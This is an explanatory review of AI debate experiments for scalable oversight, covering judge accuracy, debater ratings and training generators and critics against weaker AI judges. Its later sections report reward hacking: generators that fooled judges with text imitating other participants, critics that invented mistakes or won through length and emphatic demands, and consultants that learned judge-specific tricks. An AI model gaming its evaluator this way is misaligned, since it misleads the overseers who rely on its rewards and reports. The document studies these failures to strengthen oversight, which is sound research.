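The debaters in the story experiments helped the judge partly by quoting a text that the judge could not read. A very capable AI system may instead have the advantage of reasoning better than its supervisors, so that only the AI can find the mistake in a mathematical proof or computer program that everyone can see. With a reasoning gap like this, there is no hidden text for software to check quotations against, and a debater can help only by giving an explanation the judge can follow. Most experiments with reasoning gaps have found a weak relation, or none, between debaters' ratings and judge accuracy.

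### Debates with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine sets of questions, drawing 128 questions from each. Three sets had a text that the judge could not see. Five "closed" sets, in which the judge and the debaters had the same material, covered school mathematics, formal logic, general exam subjects, graduate-level science, and questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The ninth set used images that everyone could see. A logic question might state that Fae is a cat, add some rules about animals, and ask whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. One debater defends a valid chain of reasoning, and the other defends a copy with some statements negated.

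In the main experiment, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. On the closed tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline. GPT-3.5 did better after debates than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse. Kenton and colleagues consider the first two results the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so the debaters reasoned no better than the judge. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B.

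The researchers then rated five debaters, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge. On tasks with a hidden text, the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, as Khan and colleagues had found. On closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and judge accuracy varied less. The researchers concluded overall that stronger debaters led to "marginally higher judge accuracy".

Every debater had a positive truth advantage. It was easiest to see on the closed tasks, but there it didn't clearly grow with the debater's rating. This may be because the judge worked out many of the answers itself, so few verdicts depended on the debaters.

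However, the closed-task result is weak evidence that ratings don't matter. Only about 300 of the 512 rated debates used closed tasks, or roughly 30 for each pair of debaters, and a relation between ratings and accuracy is hard to detect when neither varies much. The ratings may also have been slightly inaccurate. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, which the researchers think may reflect a preference for models from the judge's own family.

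A comparison within one model avoids some of these problems. Gemini Pro 1.5 had a higher rating with best-of-4 than without it, but judge accuracy did not rise significantly. The debater's underlying ability was the same in both versions, so best-of-4 seems to have increased only its persuasiveness. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign because they use best-of-N as a stand-in for training debaters to win.

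### Why a better debater may not help

The judge's mistakes may also help explain the weak relation. The researchers read 12 logic debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5 had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. In the story debates, the most common cause of wrong verdicts was poorly chosen evidence. A stronger debater can choose better evidence, but it can do less to help a judge that has seen the right objection and failed to follow it, unless it can also explain the objection more simply.

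The errors were more varied in 12 debates about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer won by choosing an interpretation that favored its answer. Only two errors came from obviously poor debating by the other side.

Telling judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict did not help either. Their accuracy stayed about the same or fell. The researchers suspect that weak judges then rely on their own reasoning and disregard the better reasoning in the debate.

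### Two experiments on the same mathematics problems

*Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa, 2024), a replication with grade-school math problems from GSM8K, also found no benefit from more persuasive debaters. Across seven debaters and four judges, judge accuracy did not rise with debater rating. Judges were only slightly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

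The ratings in this experiment were a poor guide to mathematical ability. All four judges ranked GPT-4o, one of the more capable models, among the bottom three debaters. If GPT-4o tended to avoid defending false proofs, that would have lowered its rating and made the judge more accurate, hiding any benefit from skilled debating. The published results don't show whether this happened.

The same three researchers returned to GSM8K a year later with a different measure. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, define the agent score difference as

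ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

Here p_T is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_F is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the same AI has argued for that one. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the agent score difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. If the AI is trying to persuade the judge, this difference is the extra reward it gets for telling the truth.

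Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer the agent score difference to judge accuracy because accuracy depends on how often the AI is honest. In the example above, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 if a consultant always argues for it, 0.4 if the consultant always argues against it, and 0.6 on average if a coin toss decides which side the consultant takes. The agent score difference is 0.29 in all three cases. Their most extreme example is a judge who believes whatever answer the AI chooses. On a sample of GSM8K problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate without overseeing anything. The agent score difference would be zero, since the AI would score the same whether it argued for the true answer or a false one.

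The two measures are nearly equivalent when copies of one model debate each other and write simultaneously. One copy always argues for the truth and the other against it, so the judge reads the same debate in both cases and p_F equals 1 − p_T. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 80%, the agent score difference is log 4, or 1.39. Multiplying this by 174 gives a truth advantage of 241 rating points, provided the judge's probabilities match how often it picks each answer.

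The experiment used 100 GSM8K problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The logarithmic measure can give infinite scores, so the researchers used a squared-error version instead. By their formula, it equals 2(p_T − p_F) and has a maximum of 2.

| What the judge had | Agent score difference |
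|---|---|
| No arguments | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four formats) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate (four formats) | 1.37 to 1.42 |

In simultaneous debates between copies, these figures mean that the judge gave the true answer a probability of about 85% on average, compared with 81% when it read no arguments. Debate helped, but the judge could already solve most of the problems without it.

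Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also compared the agent score difference with expected agent score, their measure of debater strength. This is the average score a debater would earn if it chose its side based on the score each side would earn it. The agent score difference rose with expected agent score in all four debate formats, by 0.67 to 1.96 for each additional point. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that truth-telling becomes more attractive as debaters become more persuasive, which Khan and colleagues had also found with stories.

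### Can both results be right?

The two GSM8K experiments measured debater strength in different ways. The replication calculated Elo ratings from matches between different debaters. Expected agent score needs no such matches, and it means something quite different when a model debates a copy of itself, as the 2025 debaters seem to have done. Let p be the probability that the judge gives the true answer. With logarithmic scores and the researchers' default settings, the model would argue for the truth with probability p, and its expected score would be

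p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This comes to −0.33 whether the judge is 90% sure of the right answer or the wrong one, and −0.69 if the judge is undecided. The squared-error version has the same symmetry. So in self-play, expected agent score measures how certain the judge is after the debate, and can't show which of two models would beat the other. The 2025 result would mean that debates which made the judge more certain also tended to make it more accurate. That could be true even if debaters with higher Elo ratings don't improve accuracy.

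The debaters differed too. The replication included models as weak as Llama 2 7B and gave each debater a single turn, while the 2025 experiment used only fairly strong models and gave them several turns.

The 2025 trend is also uncertain because it rests on five debaters. For consultancy, the corresponding figure ranged from −7.2 to 6.8 depending on who spoke first and for how many turns, which suggests much of the variation is noise. The figure was 12.1 for judges that read one argument and asked no questions, so the positive relation wasn't specific to debate. The researchers describe their experiment as a small demonstration of the benchmark, and it gives little reason to set aside the replication's finding that higher-rated debaters didn't help.

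### Rating the judge as well as the debaters

If reasoning ability matters to both sides of an oversight problem, researchers can rate the overseer and the overseen separately. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) does this for several games and compares each rating with the model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies.

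Engels and colleagues began with Counting-to-21, a game in which fixed rules determine the winner. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because they can choose a number that adds up to five with the opponent's next move. The same applies to 11, 6 and 1, so the first player should open with 1. The researchers asked language models to write programs that play the game, then rated the programs based on their matches.

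They expected a model's rating in a game, E, to depend on its general ability, g, in three stages:

- E = E₁ when g is below g₁, because the model is too weak to play usefully.
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂, where α is the number of points gained in the game for each point of general ability.
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂, because further ability no longer helps.

The Counting-to-21 ratings roughly followed this pattern. The game's rules set the upper limit, because once a program plays perfectly, a more capable model cannot write a better one.

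For debate, Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each of four datasets. Two of the datasets were closed tasks on logic and common misconceptions that Kenton and colleagues had used, and the other two had a hidden text. The judge won if it chose the correct answer, and the debating model won if the judge chose the incorrect one, so these ratings need labels. A debating model's rating shows how often its debates mislead the judge, not how persuasive it is against other debaters.

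On the misconception questions, the debaters' ratings stayed flat as their general ability increased, while the judges' ratings rose. The logic questions and the QuALITY stories gave similar results. On the fourth dataset, which asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, both sets of ratings were mostly flat.

Engels and colleagues find this promising, because more capable debaters did not mislead judges more often. But the debaters' ratings also didn't fall, as they would have if more capable debaters had made judges more accurate. This flat trend is consistent with the weak results on closed tasks, but for QuALITY it conflicts with Khan and colleagues' finding that judges did better with stronger debaters. Twenty questions per dataset are too few to tell which result is right. The judges' rising ratings are also ambiguous, because more capable judges may evaluate arguments better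 or may just know more of the answers.

The researchers also used the fitted ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 Chatbot Arena points above the first overseer. Their estimate for debate was 51.7%, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Their estimates for the other three oversight games they studied were lower, at 9% to 14%, but random play almost never wins those games.

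### Debaters that choose their own side

In real use, an AI system would usually defend the answer it had come up with. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by looking only at cases where the assigned answer was the one Gemini Pro 1.5 would have chosen. The model's choice was correct for 84% of the closed questions. Judges were much more likely to notice a wrong choice in a debate than in a consultancy, but somewhat less likely to accept a correct one.

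*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests debate on 976 programming problems, where hidden tests determine whether a program works, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solver must infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid. A model called the proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether to agree or disagree. A weaker model, the judge, sees the problem, the solution and both models' arguments, then rules on whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

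They scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines how often that verdict is right with the share of solutions deserving it that receive it. The largest Qwen model in the study solved 73.7% of the programming problems, so a judge that approved all its solutions would be 73.7% accurate. The judge's macro-F1 would be only about 42%, because its F1 for "incorrect" verdicts would be zero.

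The table shows the gain from debate over consultancy under the study's main prompts. The last column gives the share of the reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater / judge | Task | Problems solved alone | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checked: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
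| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points (p = 0.23) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points (p = 0.93) | 67% / 53% |

A debater that solves more problems than the judge doesn't necessarily help the judge. Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B each solved about 9 percentage points more problems than their judges, but only the Qwen judge benefited from debate. The two pairs differed in how well the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at this than a judge that saw only the problem and the solution, and with the critic's help the judge came within 3 points of the critic's score. In the two unsuccessful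 pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge.

The judges also treated criticism differently. In the successful pairs, they usually tested the critic's claims, for instance by working through an example. The gpt-oss judge checked solutions much less often when a critic was present, and tended to summarise what the critic had claimed. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the study can't show which mattered more. The researchers acknowledge that, with only five pairs, they also can't rule out some other benefit of using more capable models.

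### How large is the benefit from a critic?

In the pairs where debate helped, it did so mostly by making judges approve fewer wrong solutions. Their approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce a similar gain, so the benefit didn't come merely from giving the judge more to read.

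The size of the gain depended on the judge's instructions and ability. With a simpler prompt, the 14-point gain for the first Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, which made it reject too many correct solutions in consultancy. When the researchers kept the original prompt but also used Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the gain fell to 3.3 points. In both cases, the judge's score improved in consultancy and barely changed in debate. A critic therefore adds less when the judge can already evaluate the solution well.

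The choice of macro-F1 had only a small effect on the result. According to the team's follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, judges that gave random verdicts but approved solutions as often as the real judges did would score about 1 point higher in debate than in consultancy for the first Qwen pair. The team also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is zero for random verdicts, and debate still beat consultancy in all five settings where it had helped, including two mathematics settings the team had added.

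These critics could agree with the proposer whenever they thought the solution was right, and the researchers caution that their explanation doesn't transfer cleanly to debates with assigned answers. The critics also had no incentive to mislead anyone. A critic trained to get bad solutions approved might recognise them and still endorse them, in which case its ability to classify solutions would no longer help the judge.

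### Discernment is not a win rate

A high win rate doesn't guarantee that a critic can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A critic that objected to every solution and always persuaded the judge would win every verdict, but the judge would reject all the correct solutions along with the incorrect ones. A less persuasive critic that objected only to faulty solutions would be more useful, provided the judge checked its objections.

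Measuring discernment requires labels, which in this study came from hidden tests and answer grids. The researchers recommend comparing the critic with the judge on the intended kind of question before relying on debate, but that requires some questions with known answers. Such questions can be hard to find even in fields with definite answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?* lists several programming and mathematics datasets that the researchers considered adding but abandoned because the machine-generated labels were often wrong.

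## What happens to win rates and accuracy when debaters are trained to win?

Most of the debaters described so far were not trained to debate. Training over thousands of debates can teach a debater a habit that works on one particular judge. A win rate that tracks the truth among untrained debaters may therefore stop tracking it once debaters are trained to win.

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems, and a judge accepts 80% of its correct solutions and 30% of its incorrect ones. The judge's overall acceptance rate is 60%. If training teaches the model to solve 70% of the problems, the overall rate rises to 65%. If training instead teaches it to write incorrect solutions that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the overall rate rises to 72%, although the model solves no more problems. Training rewards this judge hacking more than the real improvement, and a researcher who sees only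 the verdicts would think the judge hacking was the better result.

### Training a small model on story debates

Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. It then debated copies of itself, and the researchers trained it on the results with a form of direct preference optimization, which makes the better of two responses to the same prompt more likely.

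In each practice debate, one debater wrote two alternative first speeches, then two alternative second speeches to follow each, which gave four possible endings. Each second speech's score was the judge's stated confidence in that debater's answer at the end of the debate. Each first speech's score was the average for the two endings that followed from it.

The usual form of the method records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. They trained the model to prefer speech 0 to speech 1 with probability

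P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁))),

where r₀ and r₁ are the two scores. If the judge's confidence is 60% after one speech and 50% after the other, P is 67%. If it is 90% and 50%, P is 94%. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with speeches in place of players.

The debater's training used no labels, and the judge stayed the same throughout. As the debater gained about 260 rating points, judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions (p < 10⁻⁶). The accuracy gain was small relative to the rating gain, but the two had a clear positive relation, which Anthropic's earlier reinforcement learning had not produced.

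The researchers trained another copy of the model as a consultant. It became more persuasive, winning about 50% of verdicts instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. They also tested two stronger forms of consultancy, in which consultants argued for both answers without seeing each other's speeches.

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy, averaged over checkpoints |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
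| Two consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from letting the judge compare a case for each answer. The debaters' replies to each other added little, and the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, which have no replies. These results fit poorly with the original argument for debate, which relies on one debater exposing the other's errors.

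Having an opponent may still have affected what the models learned. By the end of training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start. The consultant seemed to quote less, although that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

The debater's gains also carried over to another judge from the same developer. Across checkpoints, win rates with the training judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultant had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on the training judge.

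### A generator and a critic before a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested training on a reasoning gap. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward.

In the single-player version, the model acts as a generator and writes a solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward r is the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which argues against the solution before the judge votes. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

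The judge stays fixed during training. Working alone, it solves about 67% of the problems held out from training. The generator starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so a weaker model ends up supervising a stronger one. The researchers knew the answer to every problem, but in two versions of the training they used the answers only to measure results. A third version rewarded the generator for matching the known answer, which gave an approximate upper limit for the other two.

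To detect judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the labels:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP is the number of incorrect solutions it accepts, TN is the number of incorrect solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

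Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 630 of those and 60 of the incorrect ones. Its MCC is 0.69. If it later accepts 665 of the correct solutions and 240 of the incorrect ones, the generator's reward rises from 69% to 90.5%, but the MCC falls to 0.23. Judge accuracy falls less sharply, from 87% to 72.5%, which is just above the 70% it would get by accepting every solution.

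In the single-player runs, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and the generator's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed steady for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Generator's peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

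The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the known answers. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. It also pools four debate runs with different settings and three single-player runs, and only one run used known answers. The researchers consider the steadier accuracy more important than the extra 2 points.

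The steadier accuracy may come partly from slower learning. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. A generator that learns more slowly should take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, which could account for some of the delay in judge hacking. Slower learning doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, though.

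The transcripts do show a difference in behaviour. In the single-player runs, the generator learned to add text imitating other participants, and about 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Generators trained with a critic did not develop the same habits, though they still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

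### Why new questions don't expose judge hacking

Khan and colleagues checked their result on questions they had not used in their tournament. That is a sensible test for debaters tuned with best-of-N, but Kenton and colleagues found that it may not reveal judge hacking in trained debaters. The model did much better on its training problems than on held-out ones when the reward came from known answers. The gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge's verdicts, and it stayed fairly small when the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size.

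Their explanation is that a judge's errors are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. A trick that works on the judge in algebra will probably work in geometry too. A high win rate on new questions therefore shows that the debater has learned something general, but that could be a way to fool the judge.

Comparing solutions in pairs, the kind of comparison that an Elo rating summarises, did not help either. In one experiment, the generator hacked the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

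### When the critic wins almost everything

The debate results above come from runs that limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for length. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the generator's accuracy collapsed in such runs. They attribute the critic's advantage to moving second, which lets it fit its attack to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

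No one could have detected the problem from the critic's win rate alone. A critic might win 95% of its debates because the generator is wrong 95% of the time and the critic explains the errors well. But if the generator is right 70% of the time, an accurate judge would side with the critic in only 30% of debates, so most of the critic's wins must be undeserved. Telling these cases apart requires labels to measure the generator's true accuracy.

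A rating computed from cross-play has the same weakness. A critic that has learned to write at greater length will beat generators that earlier critics could not, so its rating will rise just as it would if it had become better at finding mistakes. Kenton and colleagues used cross-play to track the word-limited runs, matching generators and critics from slightly different stages of training. The generator kept improving until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, and neither seemed to cycle through the same strategies. But the evidence that the generator had become better at mathematics came from the labels, not from cross-play.

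Even the word-limited critic did not follow its standard instructions, which were to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Critics with more combative instructions ended up behaving the same way, because both kinds got more reward for winning. The critics in the earlier study of programming problems and puzzles were useful partly because they could endorse solutions they believed were right, and training a critic to win verdicts may stop it from doing so.

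Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that, like a lawyer, argues one side whatever the facts, as long as this makes the generator more accurate, because the finished system would keep only the generator's first answer. They are less happy with the critic's methods, which included emphatic formatting and demands that the judge reject the solution. They also worry that a word limit could stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

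The critic seems to struggle to persuade the judge rather than to recognise errors. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used labels to train critics against a fixed generator. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do it well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because the judge seldom changed its verdict. A debater's win rate can therefore understate its knowledge as well as overstate it.

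### A weaker judge and a third turn

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. A generator trained without a critic then hacked the judge even sooner. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the generator answer the critic slowed it further. With both changes, the generator was nearly as accurate as one trained with only a critic and the stronger judge. Letting the generator answer had not helped with the stronger judge, whose MCC was already holding up without it.

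The debates were less encouraging, because the critic often bluffed, for instance by inventing mistakes, and the generator responded with accusations. But the third turn seemed to draw the judge's attention back to the mathematics, which may be why it helped.

In another test, the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but further training overrode the instruction, and its accuracy recovered to a peak similar to that of generators given normal instructions. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. The researchers regard this as a mild test, since a model whose tendency to deceive came from training might not lose it so easily.

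### Can accuracy rise while the judge gets worse?

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so judge hacking got worse during training.

A generator can still learn from a judge misled by a critic, as long as the judge is informative on average, according to Arcadia Alignment, a research group that ran related experiments in 2026. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct, and the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of the correct solutions and 5% of the incorrect ones. The judge is right 42.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Yet a correct solution earns 0.15 more on average than an incorrect one, so training still rewards the generator for solving the problem. The hacked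 judge in the MCC example, which accepted 95% of correct solutions and 80% of incorrect ones, gives correct solutions the same advantage but is right 72.5% of the time.

If the critic beats every solution, the advantage disappears and the generator learns nothing useful. This may be why accuracy collapsed in the Google DeepMind runs without word limits but rose in the experiments by Wells and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues suggest a different reason why those experiments contrast with their own main results. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why it was handicapped with a 768-token cap on its private reasoning. The two projects also used different models and problem sets, so the cause is uncertain.

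### Does the critic need training too?

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N as a cheaper substitute for training, so it could vary the pressure on each player separately. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced more than 52,000 texts and cost about $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weaker judge then read the arguments and estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

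If the 50 solutions are in order from the lowest score (k = 1) to the highest (k = 50), best-of-n selects solution k with probability

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ.

Every solution has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, but the top solution has an 18% chance when n is 10. The same formula with the order reversed selects the critiques that damage a solution most.

On ten programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the generator's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On visual puzzles, by contrast, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. On formal proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal hurt, and letting the generator think longer worked better than debate.

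Choosing the most damaging critiques made no significant difference on any of the three tasks. An ordinary instruction-following critic seemed to be enough without further optimisation. Arcadia Alignment doesn't treat the question as settled, because the main tests used only 28 questions and the estimates became noisier as the selection grew stricter. According to a follow-up comment on the group's post, extra critiques helped a lot when used to average out noise in the judge's scores, but generally helped little when used to find the harshest attack.

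One published example shows that a critique can win without being closely tied to the truth. The solution was a program that used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For a centre with two outer points, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also arrived at 6 for this case and left the solution with a 59% chance of winning. A stronger critique arrived at 4, presented the mismatch as a failure of the formula, and cut that chance to zero.

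The right answer is 5. The first step reaches one outer point. Every two steps after that lead back through the centre and have an even chance of ending at the other outer point, so reaching it takes four more steps on average. The judge was right to reject the program, but the counterexample that persuaded the judge contained an arithmetic error, and the critic's win rate still counts this as a full win.

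Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary experiments, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training on the judge alone, so they call it essential to train both players together. The two findings may be compatible, because best-of-N only chooses among solutions to one question, while reinforcement learning can build up a habit that works on every question. A fixed critic might therefore be good enough at first and fail once the generator has learned how to get past it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, which would include a fixed judge combined with a fixed critic.

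### Knowing when to stop

With labels, the single-player method would be a reasonable choice. A researcher could save the generator at its peak of 72.6%, only about 2 points below debate, without the extra compute and complexity of training a critic.

Without labels, researchers can't tell when accuracy peaked. The reward keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall, so researchers who see only the reward have reason to keep training. A method whose accuracy reaches its peak and stays there is much safer, because they can stop at almost any later point and still have a generator close to its best. A method with a slightly higher peak would therefore be a poor choice if its accuracy soon dropped.

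Debate accuracy stayed near its peak throughout training, but only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. They could see that an unlimited critic reduced accuracy because they had the correct answers. On a task without known answers, the first sign of trouble would be a critic that wrote more and won more, and someone would have to read the debates to judge whether its objections were good.

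## Can verdicts alone separate persuasiveness from truthfulness?

Without labels, a researcher knows only who won each debate and which answer the winner defended. From this, they can estimate how good each debater is at winning and how much easier one answer is to defend than the other, but they can't tell whether the easier answer is the true one. The debate studies described so far don't state this argument explicitly, but it follows from the rating formula they use.

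### Skill and ease of defence

Suppose debater i defends answer a and debater j defends answer b. The simplest model of the verdict adds the effect of the debaters to the effect of the answers, on the logarithmic scale behind Elo ratings:

log-odds that the judge picks i's answer = (sᵢ − sⱼ) + (e_a − e_b).

Here s is a debater's skill, and e is how easy an answer is to defend before this judge. If the debaters swap answers, the skill difference stays the same and the ease difference changes sign. Half the sum of the two log-odds is therefore the skill difference, and half their difference is the ease difference.

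In an earlier example, X beat Y 70% of the time when defending answer a and 50% of the time when defending answer b. Those win rates correspond to leads of 147 and 0 rating points. Half the sum of the leads is X's advantage in strength over Y, about 74 points. Half their difference is the advantage of defending a instead of b, which is also about 74 points.

Khan and colleagues average the win rates instead, which gives 60% and a lead of 70 points. This is slightly too low because win rates change more slowly the further they are from 50%. If the answers were equally easy, a 74-point lead would give X a win rate of 60.4%. The easier answer raises that by 9.6 percentage points, while the harder one lowers it by 10.4.

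The discrepancy grows when one answer is much easier to defend. If answer a were worth 400 points more than answer b, X would win 94% of its debates with a and 13% with b. Averaging those win rates gives X a lead of only 25 points, although it is still 74 points more skilled. Under this model, averaging shrinks the gap but never puts the wrong debater ahead.

Under the model, an answer is worth the same number of points to every debater, but in Khan and colleagues' tournament the correct answer was worth more to stronger debaters. Researchers can account for this by having each debater argue against a copy of itself. The skill difference is then zero, so the verdicts show how much easier answer a is to defend than answer b for that debater. This requires repeated debates on each question but no labels.

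"Skill" in this model only means skill at winning, and judge hacking counts towards it.

### Swapping every label

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the people who judged GPT-4-Turbo's debates chose the correct answer 88% of the time. Suppose we keep every argument and verdict from that experiment but swap which answer is labeled correct. Judge accuracy drops to 12%, and the truth advantage goes from +346 rating points to −346. Any calculation that uses only the verdicts must give the same result before and after the swap, so it cannot distinguish a judge who is right 88% of the time from one who is right 12% of the time.

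Nobody believes that the labels in that experiment are reversed, because readers with unlimited time agreed on them and anyone can check them against the stories. But this evidence comes from outside the debates, and a researcher with an unsolved question doesn't have it.

Repeated self-play debates reduce the problem to a single unknown number. Suppose that, on every question, the judge picks the easier answer in 80% of the debates. Let f be the share of questions on which the easier answer is also the true one. Then

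judge accuracy = 0.8f + 0.2(1 − f).

Suppose that in 80% of debates the judge picks the answer that is easier to argue for, regardless of which answer is true. The judge is then right 80% of the time if the easier answer is always true, 50% of the time if it is true on half the questions, and 20% of the time if it is never true. The verdicts show how often the judge picks the easier answer but not how often that answer is true, so we can't calculate the judge's accuracy from them alone.

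An answer can be easier to defend because it is true and has more evidence behind it, because the judge already believed it, or because the rules favour it. In the 2018 pixel game, Irving and colleagues found that successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and that it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. They think this was probably because debaters could reveal only the digit's own pixels. The rules didn't let the honest player disprove an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white. Rules can also make a correct answer harder to defend. Under one set of instructions in Kenton and colleagues' training experiments, the judge had to reject any solution that cited an advanced result without proving it, even if the final answer was right.

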